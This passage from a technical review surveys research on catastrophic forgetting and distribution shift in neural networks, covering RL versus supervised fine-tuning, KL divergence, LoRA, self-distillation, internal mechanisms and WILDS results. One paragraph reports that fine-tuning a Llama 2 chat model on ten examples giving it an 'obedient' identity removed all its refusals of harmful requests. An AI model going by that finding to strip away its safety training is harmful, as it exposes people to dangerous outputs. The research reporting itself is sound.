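Part of the measured loss came from how the models formatted their answers. Some models trained on narrow data gave a number where the test required a letter, or put the answer inside program code. Forgetting appeared much larger when the researchers tested the programming models without worked examples in the prompt. A model that answers in the wrong format may still have the ability being tested, but software that reads its output automatically would fail.

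Earlier papers reported heavier losses. Harmon and colleagues cite a study by Yun Luo and others in which fine-tuning lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by about 10 percent. They also cite several studies that found severe forgetting when models were trained on one task after another. Much of the difference probably arises because those experiments resemble the laboratory sequences of separate tasks, whereas released models are mostly trained on broader mixtures. Developers are also unlikely to release a model that has visibly lost its general abilities, so a sample of released models leaves out many of the failures. Forgetting during further fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety training.

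Harmon and colleagues also tried to undo forgetting by merging models, averaging the weights from before and after training. Merging needs no old data, but it didn't work reliably. One merged model improved slightly. Another, made from OpenThinker3, often repeated words and never reached an answer. The toy detector shows why averaging can fail. With weights halfway between its German weights (0.5, 0.5) and its later American weights (0, 0.5), it outputs 0.75 for the pedestrian and 0.25 for the mailbox, both of which are wrong. Earlier successful merges often combined eight or more models. Harmon and colleagues combined only two, whose weights may also have differed more than usual.

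### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

Developers usually fine-tune language models in one of two ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce fixed example answers written by people or other models. In on-policy reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that reinforcement learning causes much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions or using software tools, and a robot model with 7 billion weights on picking up a can. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure. They measured forgetting by testing the language models on six unrelated benchmarks and the robot on opening and closing drawers.

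A method can appear to forget less because it has learned less, as in the rotated-digit experiment. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best results at the same accuracy on the new task. As that accuracy rose, scores on old tasks hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell sharply with SFT. In mathematics, even a small SFT gain on the new task came with a large loss on the old ones.

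Reinforcement learning differs from SFT in two ways. The model trains on its own answers, and it also learns from wrong answers by becoming less likely to give them. To separate these effects, the researchers tested two more methods on the science questions. Training only on the model's own correct answers caused about as little forgetting as full reinforcement learning. Training on fixed right and wrong answers from outside the model caused about as much forgetting as SFT. Reinforcement learning therefore caused less forgetting because the model trained on its own answers.

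### KL divergence on the new task

Shenfeld and colleagues explain this result by how far training moves the model's output probabilities. They measure the distance by the KL divergence between the original model and the fine-tuned one:

KL = sum over all outputs of p × ln(p / q)

Here p is the original model's probability for an output and q is the fine-tuned model's. The KL divergence is 0 if these probabilities are the same for every output, and large if the fine-tuned model gives a probability near 0 to an output that was likely under the original model.

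Their toy task shows how two models can be equally accurate but lie at different distances from the original. A small network is given a handwritten digit and must output a digit of the same parity, so any even digit is correct for a picture of a 4. Suppose the original network outputs "4" with probability 0.50, "0" with 0.30 and "9" with 0.20. Reinforcement learning rewards both even answers, so it might change these probabilities to 0.62, 0.37 and 0.01. SFT with the label "0" for every even digit might change them to 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01. Both networks are right 99 percent of the time, but the KL divergence is 0.43 after reinforcement learning and 2.20 after SFT.

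The actual networks had also learned to classify pictures of clothing, and the researchers measured how much of this ability the networks lost. When forgetting was plotted against the KL divergence on the digits, the results of all training methods fell on one curve, which accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). The size of the weight changes accounted for less, with R² values between 0.34 and 0.58, even when weighted by Fisher information as in elastic weight consolidation. Changes in the network's internal activity gave at most 0.55.

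If the distance is what matters, SFT on well-chosen labels should do as well as reinforcement learning. The best labels keep the original network's relative probabilities for the correct answers, so in the example they would be "4" for 62.5 percent of such pictures and "0" for the rest. SFT on labels like these caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Finding them requires a list of every correct answer, which is easy for ten digits but impossible for an essay or a computer program, so the researchers tested such labels only in the toy task.

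They also proved that, in a simplified setting, reinforcement learning finds the correct solution closest to the original model. The proof measures the distance with p and q swapped and relies on an assumption about the set of possible models that neural networks don't generally satisfy.

In the language models, the R² was only 0.71, which Shenfeld and colleagues attribute to noise in their measurements. Even so, a developer couldn't use this curve to predict accurately how much a particular model will forget. The researchers also have no explanation for why a large shift on the new task should reduce performance on old ones, and they haven't tested the relationship in the largest models.

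### Reinforcement learning on unfamiliar tasks

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that earlier tests were too easy. One well-known comparison used datasets two to seven years older than the model, so the pretraining data may have included similar material, which would make the new skills easier to keep. Their benchmark has five tasks released between May and October 2025: medical questions, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts, all with images. They chose tasks on which the models, before fine-tuning, did poorly and gave the correct answers low probability.

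The models, from the Qwen3-VL family, learned the tasks one after another. The table shows average accuracy in percent for the model with 4 billion weights. Its last column uses the original definition of backward transfer, calculated from the averages:

| Method | Just after learning each task | After all five tasks | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8 | 40.3 | −28.1 |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | −13.6 |
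| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7 | 52.2 | −8.2 |
| GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | −17.7 |
| CPO | 69.7 | 67.3 | −3.0 |

GRPO is the reinforcement learning method that Shenfeld and colleagues used for language models, and GSPO is a later variant. Models trained with either method forgot a great deal. After all five tasks, the GRPO model scored 15.3 percent on navigation, below the 20.8 percent it had scored before any training. But SFT caused far more forgetting, including in the models with 2 and 8 billion weights. SFT also reduced general abilities more. On eleven other tests, the average score of the model with 4 billion weights fell from 59.5 to 53.1 with GRPO and to 44.9 with SFT.

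These results support the claim that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT, but they contradict the idea that it causes none. In the released models, however, Harmon and colleagues saw so little difference between the two methods that they analysed them together. Among the models trained with reinforcement learning, forgetting ranged from 1.3 percent for Intellect-2 to 21.4 percent for a mathematics model that sometimes produced random text in several languages. Because these models also differ in their data and starting points, they provide weaker evidence about the effect of the training method than a controlled comparison does.

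### Which inputs the KL divergence should cover

Luo and colleagues also dispute which inputs should be used to measure the KL divergence. For the pedestrian detector, the measure used by Shenfeld and colleagues would compare the old and new detectors' outputs on American images. But forgetting means doing worse on German images, and the detector's outputs could change a lot on those while changing little on American ones. According to Luo and colleagues, the new task's inputs are a good substitute only if they are similar enough to the old task's.

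They proved a limit on forgetting based on old inputs:

change in average reward on the old task ≤ B × √(H × D / 2)

B is the largest possible difference in reward between two answers to the same question, and H is the maximum number of tokens in an answer. D is the average KL divergence per token, measured on the old model's answers to questions from the old task. In words, if the new model would continue the old model's answers in nearly the same way, its average reward on the old task can't have changed much.

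The proof combines standard inequalities. The difference in average reward is at most B times the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to the same set of answers. By Pinsker's inequality, this difference in probability is at most the square root of half the KL divergence between the models' distributions over complete answers. That divergence is at most H × D because it adds up over the tokens.

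With rewards between 0 and 1 and answers of up to 200 tokens, a D of 0.0001 limits the change in reward to 0.1. If D is 0.01, the limit is 1, which is uninformative because the reward can't change by more than that anyway. A high D also doesn't prove that the model has forgotten anything, since it may be giving the same answers in different words.

The experiments don't settle the dispute, because Luo and colleagues tested whether penalising the KL divergence on the new task prevents forgetting, not whether that divergence predicts it. (They say Shenfeld and colleagues credit such a penalty with part of reinforcement learning's advantage, but the main runs in *RL's Razor* used no penalty.) They conclude that the penalty doesn't reliably help, although it reduced forgetting in both models they tried it on. With the penalty, the model with 2 billion weights learned so much less that its final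 accuracy fell from 44.3 to 42.3 percent.

The paper's own method, CPO, penalises changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks, so it needs no old data. It had the best final accuracy at all three model sizes. A developer who has kept the old images and labels can check for forgetting most simply by testing the new model on them. The KL divergence on old inputs is more useful when the developer has only the images.

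### Model size

Larger models seem to forget less, but the evidence depends on how forgetting is measured. In the Qwen2.5 Coder series, forgetting after pretraining on code was 6.8, 7.6, 8.0 and 6.4 percent for models with 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, which shows no steady trend. But the larger models started with more knowledge, and as a share of each model's initial knowledge, forgetting fell from 13 percent in the smallest to 9 percent in the largest.

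Shenfeld and colleagues found no such benefit when they compared models at the same accuracy on the new task. They applied SFT on the science questions to models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights. The larger models started with better general abilities but still lost a substantial part of them in reaching high accuracy. Yun Luo and others reported more forgetting in larger models, within a range of 1 to 7 billion weights. A developer therefore can't assume that a bigger model will solve the problem of forgetting.

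### Step size and overtraining

A simpler way to reduce forgetting is to take smaller training steps, by lowering the learning rate. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four models with 1 billion weights each to behave as assistants, using a range of learning rates. They compared the models at the same training loss, so that none would forget less just because it had learned less. All lost some general ability, but those trained with larger steps lost more.

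Their explanation is that the shift in the model's internal features grows in proportion to the step size, while the reduction in loss grows more slowly. For example, suppose a small step lowers the loss by 1 and shifts the features by 1, while a step four times as large lowers the loss by 2 and shifts the features by 4. Lowering the loss by 4 then takes either four small steps, which shift the features by 4 in total, or two large steps, which shift them by 8. Training with small steps takes longer.

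Step size may also explain why more pretraining can make a model worse, which Springer and colleagues (2025) call catastrophic overtraining. The model with more pretraining is better at first, but after the same fine-tuning it has less general ability than one with less pretraining. This differs from loss of plasticity because, according to Rofin and colleagues, overtrained models learn the new material readily but forget the old more easily.

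They trace the problem to the curvature of the loss. On a simple bowl-shaped loss, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − (step size × curvature). If the curvature exceeds 2 divided by the step size, the weights overshoot the minimum by more each time. Large steps therefore keep a model out of narrow valleys. Developers usually shrink the steps towards the end of pretraining, which lets the model settle in a narrower valley, where later changes to the weights do more damage.

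Researchers have only partial evidence that large language models follow the bowl-shaped picture, because their training uses small random batches and adjusts the step size separately for each weight. The fine-tuning experiments also only cover models with up to 1 billion weights.

### Low-rank updates

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, restricts the kind of change that fine-tuning can make. It freezes the original weights and adds a correction to some of the layers:

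new weights = old weights + B × A

A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million old weights. If A has 16 rows and B has 16 columns, training changes only about 131,000 numbers, or 0.8 percent as many. The correction reduces each input to 16 numbers, so it can respond to at most 16 independent directions among the inputs. For any input at right angles to all of them, the layer's output stays the same, just as tasks at right angles don't interfere in the linear theory.

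LoRA usually reduces forgetting, but it also limits learning. Biderman and colleagues found both effects when they compared it with full fine-tuning in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024). A low-rank change can still do a lot of damage if old tasks rely on the directions it alters. Low rank also does not explain why reinforcement learning forgets less than SFT, since Shenfeld and colleagues found that both changed the weights at full rank.

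Because LoRA leaves the old weights intact, developers can remove the correction and recover the original model exactly. They could also keep a separate correction for each task, although, as with masks, the system would have to know which one to use.

### Self-distillation

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, and often developers have only examples of good ones. *Self-distillation fine-tuning*, which researchers at MIT proposed in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), turns such examples into on-policy training. It uses the same model as both student and teacher:

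1. The student receives a question and writes its own answer.
2. The teacher receives the question together with an expert's example, and calculates its probabilities for each next token of the student's answer.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The student is therefore trained on text it generates itself, as in reinforcement learning, while the new information comes from the example. The teacher provides the new skill here, whereas learning without forgetting uses recorded probabilities to preserve old answers.

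*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* reports that one model learned three skills in sequence while keeping the earlier ones and its unrelated abilities. Three skills are a short sequence, however, and in the linear theory forgetting can keep building up over many tasks.

*Learning without Overwriting* (2026) gives theoretical guarantees for self-distillation and SFT, and finds little difference between them in learning a single task. Any advantage of self-distillation should therefore appear in what the model retains as it learns further tasks. *iSDFT* (2026) points out that the original self-distillation method moves the student all the way to the teacher's probabilities, which favours new learning over stability. iSDFT can instead set a target between the student's probabilities and the teacher's.

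Self-distillation also relies on the model's ability to use an example in its context window. If the example doesn't improve the teacher's answers, the student has nothing to learn. An ordinary pedestrian detector has no context window, so its developers would need a different kind of model to use the method.

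## Studies of what changes inside a network that forgets

A network that fails on an old task may have lost the information it needs, or may still contain it but no longer use it correctly. The toy detector is an example of the second case. After American training, it outputs 0.5 for the German pedestrian instead of 1, but doubling every output would correct this and leave the mailbox at 0. If training had driven both weights to 0, the pedestrian and the mailbox would produce the same output, and no later correction could separate them.

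### Probes and relearning tests

Researchers usually use a linear probe to test whether a network retains information about an old task. They freeze the network, remove its last layer and train a new linear classifier on the remaining layers' output, using labelled examples of the old task. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022) measures forgetting in these layers as the drop in the probe's accuracy between two points in training.

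Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, distinguish shallow forgetting, which a probe can recover, from deep forgetting, which it cannot. In their image classifiers, replaying a few old images prevented most deep forgetting, but shallow forgetting persisted until the replay buffer was large. When the buffer is small, many boundaries between the classes fit the stored images perfectly, and the one that training finds often misclassifies other old images. Pretrained networks showed almost no deep forgetting.

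But a probe can make a network's memory look better than it is. The probe trains on the old task's labels, so it can do fairly well with features that the network learned from other tasks. Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, therefore compare the loss with what the network had gained:

relative forgetting = (accuracy just after the task − accuracy later) / (accuracy just after the task − accuracy just before it)

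Hess and colleagues trained networks on a sequence of 19 image tasks and found that, except on the first few, the features lost nearly everything they had gained from learning a task. Probe accuracy can fall much less than the network's own accuracy even when this happens. Suppose that a network's accuracy on a five-class task rises from 20 to 80 percent during training and later falls to 25, while a probe's accuracy rises from 60 to 80 and falls back to 62. The network loses 55 points and the probe only 18, but relative forgetting, the share of the gain that is later lost, is 0.92 for the network and 0.90 for the probe. The researchers also trained networks that skipped one task. By the end of the sequence, probes for that task did about as well on these networks as on those that had trained on it, so the surviving features weren't specific to the task.

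A relearning test measures how quickly a network regains a lost skill. Psychologists have used such tests on people since the nineteenth century, and early neural networks also relearned old material faster than they had first learned it. But general features can also speed up relearning, so a stricter test is to retrain the network on some of the old items and check whether it recovers others.

### Knowledge that survives fine-tuning

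Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, ran this stricter test on facts about invented people, which a model couldn't have learned elsewhere. They trained a model first on statements about 100,000 people, then on questions about the same people, and finally on questions about 20,000 new ones. Within the first 150 steps of the final stage, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100 percent to about 10 percent.

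The researchers then retrained copies of the model on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half. Accuracy was nearly 100 percent for copies saved during those 150 steps, and 96 percent for a copy saved at the end of the final stage. The two halves didn't overlap, so the answers must still have been in the weights. Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting and attribute it to a loss of "task alignment", the ability to apply stored knowledge to a particular kind of task.

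The effects of safety training can disappear and return in the same way. In one test, a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion weights refused every harmful request. After repeated training on ten examples that gave it a new, obedient identity, it refused none. Training on ten refusals brought its refusal rate back to about 99 percent.

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan gave a related explanation in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2024). A language model has to infer its task from the prompt, and fine-tuning can bias this inference towards the new task. A different prompt can then restore an ability that seemed lost. Palit, Draye and colleagues cite this finding in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) as evidence that a model can perform worse without having lost knowledge.

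Palit and colleagues also worked out how facts can become inaccessible. They fine-tuned a small transformer on facts about new people, with answers drawn from only half of the possible answers. Its recall of old facts with answers in the other half collapsed, then partly recovered without further training on those facts, and finally declined slowly.

The collapse occurs because the first training steps all raise the scores of the same group of answers, which shifts the internal states for old and new facts in a common direction. Suppose the model's scores for someone's home town are 5 for Rome, 3 for Paris and 2 for Boston, and all the new people live in American cities. A shift that adds 4 to every American city puts Boston first with 6, though Rome still ranks above Paris. Later, the model has to learn which American city belongs to which person. The shift hinders this because normalisation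 layers rescale each internal state to a fixed size, and the shift takes up most of it. Training therefore shrinks the shift, and Rome ranks first again, but changes specific to each fact keep accumulating and cause the slow, lasting decline.

In OLMo 2, an open language model with 1 billion weights, recall of real facts recovered when the new facts were random details about invented people, but not when they were the manufacturers of real products. A product's type is a clue to its manufacturer, so the shift remained useful and training never reversed it. In both cases, removing the single largest direction of change from each weight matrix in the transformer's layers restored most of the old facts that had become inaccessible, though the model also lost some of the new facts. Removing a random direction of the same size made no difference.

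### Features that fade or overlap

Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, describe how a network can lose the features themselves. They treat each feature, such as a curved edge, as a vector in the space of a layer's activity. The vector's length is the strength of the feature, and later layers detect the feature with a matching readout vector. If training changes the feature's direction but not the readout, performance drops, but a new readout can restore it. Training can also reduce the feature's capacity, which measures how distinct it is from the other features:

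capacity of feature i = (φi · φi)² / sum over all features j of (φi · φj)²

Here φi is the vector for feature i. Two features of length 1 at right angles each have a capacity of 1. If training turns one of them until they are 60 degrees apart, which Masip and colleagues call overlap, both capacities fall to 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8. If training then halves the length of one of them, which they call fading, its capacity falls to 0.5. Later layers can't recover the lost capacity.

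Their simplified model agrees with the theory by Shan and colleagues that forgetting is worst when tasks share features but use them in conflicting ways. Adding layers made forgetting worse in this model, though, while Shan and colleagues found that deeper networks forgot less after learning one new task.

Masip and colleagues also trained a vision transformer on five pairs of image classes in turn. They tracked its features with a crosscoder, a tool that finds matching features in several versions of a network. When they rebuilt the original readout for each earlier task, accuracy recovered on the first task but hardly improved on the others, which suggests that the features for those other tasks had faded. They call the result preliminary because the experiment was small and a crosscoder only approximates a network's real features.

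### Output embeddings of rare words

Probes show whether information survives, but not which weight changes caused the forgetting. Researchers can identify those changes by repeating the training with one group of weights frozen and measuring how much less the network forgets. Han, Song and Park (2026) did this in *A Deafening Silence* with language models of up to 1.4 billion weights that trained on Korean text, measuring forgetting as the rise in loss on English text and code.

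Much of the forgetting came from the output embeddings of tokens that were rare in the Korean text. A token's output embedding is a list of weights, and the model scores the token by taking the dot product of those weights and the model's final internal state. Freezing the output embedding weights with the smallest gradients reduced forgetting by 31 to 51 percent in five of six settings, without reducing what the models learned. Freezing weights with similarly small gradients elsewhere had almost no effect.

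An English word that never appears in the Korean text is a wrong answer at every position, so each training step lowers its score slightly. The gradient for its output embedding is:

gradient = probability of the token × final internal state

The probability is tiny, so this should hardly matter. But the models train with Adam, a common version of gradient descent that adjusts the step for each weight:

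step = learning rate × average gradient / (typical gradient size + ε)

If the gradient keeps the same sign, its average is about as large as its typical size, and the weight takes nearly a full step even when the gradient is very small. The constant ε is normally 0.00000001, which is too small to prevent this. With a typical gradient size of 0.00000005, the weight takes 83 percent of a full step. Han and colleagues raised ε to 0.0001 for the output embeddings only, which cuts the step to 0.05 percent of its full size. Tokens that are common in the new text have larger gradients, so the change shrinks their steps much less.

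This change removed 39.4 to 67.9 percent of the forgetting in the seven stable settings, which covered models with 410 million to 12 billion weights. In an eighth setting, the smallest model collapsed at its usual learning rate. Results varied between runs. With six runs instead of three, the average reduction for the 410-million-weight model fell from 43.8 to 32.7 percent, and two of the six runs showed little benefit.

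Han and colleagues edited the embeddings after training, but this reversed less than 5 percent of the forgetting. They subtracted the direction in which the absent tokens had moved together. Removing it completely barely changed forgetting and made the models lose much of what they had learned about Korean. The rest of the change in those embeddings had partly compensated for the drift, and removing that part instead increased forgetting by a factor of 1.6 to 2.4.

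Developers can estimate the risk of forgetting before training by measuring the share of the old text made up of tokens that appear fewer than 1,000 times in the new data. For the 410-million-weight model, this share was 34 percent when the new data was mathematics, 56 percent when it was program code and 63 percent when it was Korean. The loss on old text rose by 0.04, 0.08 and 0.66 respectively. The share was therefore enough to rank the three datasets correctly, but not to predict the size of the increase.

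Where a network forgets depends on the new data. When models trained on ordinary English instructions, most of the forgetting came from other layers, and the change to ε removed only 6 to 15 percent of it. Zheng and colleagues got their best result by freezing the layers nearest the input, which raised accuracy on old tasks from 11 to 44 percent. When Han and colleagues tested the same approach with Korean text, it made both forgetting and new learning worse. In small image networks, the damage was mostly near the output.

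A similar drift may help explain why a detector retrained on highway data is prone to forget the pedestrian category, since "pedestrian" is almost always the wrong label in that data.

### Circuits after supervised and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning usually causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) looked for the reason in attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which has 3 billion weights, to answer science questions.

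To find the attention heads that matter, the researchers ran the model on a chemistry question and on an altered version, for example with a different molecule. They replaced the activity of some heads in the first run with their activity in the second. Using a search procedure, they looked for a circuit, a small set of heads whose replacement changed the answer to match the altered question.

The original model's circuit had 297 of the 576 heads. After SFT, the circuit had about 265 heads and included 52 percent of the original ones, while after reinforcement learning it had about 296 and included 68 percent. Random sets of the same sizes would include 46 and 51 percent of the original circuit, so the SFT figure is only slightly above chance. SFT may have reorganised the model thoroughly, or the circuit search may give unstable results. Running the search twice on the unchanged model would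 help distinguish these explanations.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Reinforcement learning started from the SFT model, so the study measures its effect when added after SFT. The circuits come from chemistry questions, which belong to the new task, so they are only indirect evidence about the heads behind older abilities.

A result from Rojas Nunez and colleagues conflicts with the explanation by Shenfeld and colleagues. The model trained with reinforcement learning kept more of its old abilities than the SFT model did, even though it had a larger KL divergence from the original model. KL divergence can therefore be a poor guide to forgetting even when it is measured on old tasks, as Luo and colleagues recommend.

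### Repair without retraining

If fine-tuning leaves most old abilities intact, developers may be able to restore them by editing the weights. Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, propose a method that needs no data, only the weights from before and after fine-tuning. It does the following for each weight matrix:

1. Subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones.
2. Split the difference into independent patterns of change, ordered by size.
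3. Discard the patterns below a threshold, which for a square matrix is 2.86 times the median size.
4. Add the remaining patterns to the original weights.

The method is based on the assumption that the useful part of fine-tuning consists of a few large patterns, and that the many small ones are mostly noise. Abro and Tahir tested it on two models with 3 and 4 billion weights, each fine-tuned separately on seven tasks. In the 30 cases where fine-tuning had lowered a score on another benchmark by at least 3 points, the method recovered 80.9 percent of the loss on average. It kept 97.3 percent of the accuracy on the new task and 73.1 percent of the gains on other benchmarks. Abro and Tahir also tested averaging the old and new weights, which was unreliable in the tests by Harmon and colleagues. Averaging recovered 76.3 percent of the losses but kept only 55.8 percent of the gains on other benchmarks.

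In the worst case, training on medical questions lowered a model's score on school mathematics from 93.0 to 1.1 percent. The repair recovered 87.6 percent of that loss, which puts the score at about 82 percent.

The repair had mixed effects on safety. Fine-tuning a Llama model on a common-sense task lowered its refusal rate for harmful requests from 88.0 to 75.5 percent, and the repair raised it to 84.0 percent. The medical model's refusal rate rose from 95.0 to 99.5 percent after fine-tuning, but fell to 91.5 percent after the repair. Developers therefore have to test a repaired model again before they use it.

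These repairs also differ in what they remove. Abro and Tahir keep the largest patterns of change and discard the small ones, while Palit and colleagues discard the largest. Both edits restored old abilities, but Han and colleagues recovered almost nothing by subtracting a shared direction from the output embeddings of OLMo 2. The three studies used different training data and edited different weights, so their results can all be correct, but developers can't yet predict which edit will work.

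### Larger models and systems in use

Most of this evidence comes from open models with at most 4 billion weights, because the methods need access to the weights and often many training runs. The change to ε also worked in a model with 12 billion weights, but the largest model in the freezing tests that located the forgetting had 1.4 billion. Larger transformers also have normalisation layers and output embeddings, so the same mechanisms could operate in them, but it is unknown how much of their forgetting these mechanisms explain. Han and colleagues limit their explanation to optimisers like Adam that adjust the step for each weight separately, which excludes the newer optimiser Muon.

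Knowing whether a network's knowledge was erased or is only inaccessible helps developers choose a repair, since a new last layer may be enough to make inaccessible knowledge usable again. Both failures are equally dangerous to a pedestrian in front of a car, because the car doesn't brake if its detector doesn't report a person. This is true even if a probe trained later on labelled images could have found that person in the detector's internal activity.

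Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, studied Pi0, a pretrained robot model that learned simulated tasks one after another with replay. The model forgot almost nothing in the original scenes. But when they changed the scenes, for example by moving the camera or the robot's starting position, success on earlier tasks fell by an average of 16 to 48 percentage points as the model learned new ones, often to almost zero after one or two more tasks. Probes trained on the changed scenes could still recover much of the information about where the gripper and the object were, but probes trained on the original scenes did much worse on the changed ones. This suggests that the information was still present but in a form that the model's own control layers couldn't use.

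## Tests of trained models on data from elsewhere

Distribution shift can take several forms, all of which can affect a frozen detector. Often only the inputs change, which researchers call covariate shift. In fog, for example, the pixels look different, but the correct label for a pedestrian stays the same.

Class frequencies can also change. Suppose a pedestrian detector raises an alarm on 90 percent of the image crops that show a pedestrian and 5 percent of those that don't. On city streets where 20 percent of crops show a pedestrian, 82 percent of its alarms are correct. On a highway where 1 percent do, only 15 percent of its alarms are correct, even though both alarm rates are unchanged.

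Finally, the relation between input and label can change, so the same input needs a different label. *WILDS* gives an example from genetics, where a protein may bind to a stretch of DNA in one type of cell but not in another. Hospitals create the same problem when they redefine a diagnosis.

### Shortcut learning

A model can do well on familiar data for the wrong reason. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that work on standard tests but fail under harder conditions. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but did no better than guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere. It had learned to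 classify the images by position, which fit the training data as well as shape did.

The following invented example shows why training can favour a shortcut. A classifier has to tell pedestrians from mailboxes, with equal numbers of each. In the home city, the background gives the right answer for 95 percent of images, because most pedestrians are on crosswalks and most mailboxes are beside walls. The object's outline gives the right answer for only 90 percent, because some images are blurred. In another city, the background is right half the time, while the outline is as reliable as before. If the two cues fail independently, the accuracies are:

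| Rule | Home city | Other city |
|---|---|---|
| Background only | 95% | 50% |
| Outline only | 90% | 90% |
| Best combination for the home city | 95% | 50% |

In the home city, the best rule for combining the two cues does no better than the background alone. When the cues disagree there, the background is right about twice as often, so the best rule always follows it. A developer who compares models by their scores in the home city would therefore pick one that is useless in the other city.

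Gradient descent also gives the background more weight from the first step. In a linear classifier where each cue is +1 or −1 and all weights start at zero, that step raises each weight in proportion to the share of training examples in which its cue is right minus the share in which it is wrong. The difference is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 for the background and 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 for the outline. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) found that models rely on such cues even in easy tasks where one would expect them to succeed, and traced this to statistical and geometric imbalances that the cue creates in the training data.

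The home data contains evidence of the shortcut. Of 1,000 home images, 50 have a misleading background. The background rule gets all 50 wrong, while the outline rule gets about 45 right. But developers would score these images separately only if they already suspected that the model was relying on the background.

Geirhos and colleagues argue that collecting more data doesn't remove shortcuts, because large datasets have systematic biases too. Most photographs of cows show grass, however many photographs a dataset contains. A different network design can sometimes help. The network in the star-and-moon experiment was fully connected, and a convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position, couldn't have learned that shortcut.

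### Equal scores, different models

In the pedestrian and mailbox example, the best home score requires the shortcut. A model can also transfer poorly even when another model with the same home score transfers better. In the toy detector, many pairs of weights fit the German data equally well, but only one pair also classifies the mailbox correctly, and we can't tell which one from the German data alone.

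D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do about equally well on data like the training data. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier with much broader pretraining. The table gives each group's average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets:

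| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet (objects in varied settings) | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied about twenty times as much on pixelated images as on standard images. A copy's accuracy on standard images did not reliably predict its accuracy on altered ones. Even copies with similar ObjectNet scores made different mistakes. On average, two copies disagreed on 51 percent of ObjectNet images and 25 percent of standard images from the same classes.

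D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in medical models. They fine-tuned ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease and tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies' scores varied more on these images than on the standard test, and the small number of images from the new camera didn't explain the difference. The problem also appeared in linear models that predict eye pressure from genes. Among 1,000 of these models, performance on British people was only weakly correlated with performance on others (rank correlation 0.135).

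If developers test a pedestrian detector in Los Angeles and later retrain it with a new random seed, the old results may not apply to the new detector, even if both score the same in Germany. Varied training data may reduce this risk. *WILDS* found that, in most of its datasets, scores on shifted data varied only slightly more between training runs than scores on familiar data did. The paper suggests that this may be because the models were trained on data from many sources and were chosen using separate shifted data.

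### Results on real shifts

*WILDS* measures shifts that arise in practice in ten datasets of images, text, molecules and program code. Simply comparing scores at home and elsewhere can be misleading, because the task may be harder elsewhere. Wheat heads, for example, are harder to detect where the plants grow densely. For the wheat and satellite images, the researchers therefore trained another model on a mixture of old and new data, and tested both models on the new data. For the other datasets in the table, they used simpler comparisons:

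| Task | What changes | Score without the shift | Score with the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise animals in wildlife photographs | New cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Detect tumours in tissue images | New hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Find wheat heads in photographs | New locations | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| Classify land use from satellite images | Later years, worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| Detect toxic comments | Worst group instead of average | 92.2 | 56.0 |
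| Complete program code | New projects | 75.4 | 67.9 |

The wildlife score averages over species and takes both missed animals and false alarms into account. The other scores are accuracies in percent.

The table doesn't measure how common such losses are, because *WILDS* included only datasets with large losses. It excluded the driving-scene dataset, where accuracy fell by one point, and several shifts in product reviews that caused modest losses. Shifts can also make each other worse. In the satellite images, accuracy differed between regions only when the images came from later years, so testing each change separately would have missed the difference.

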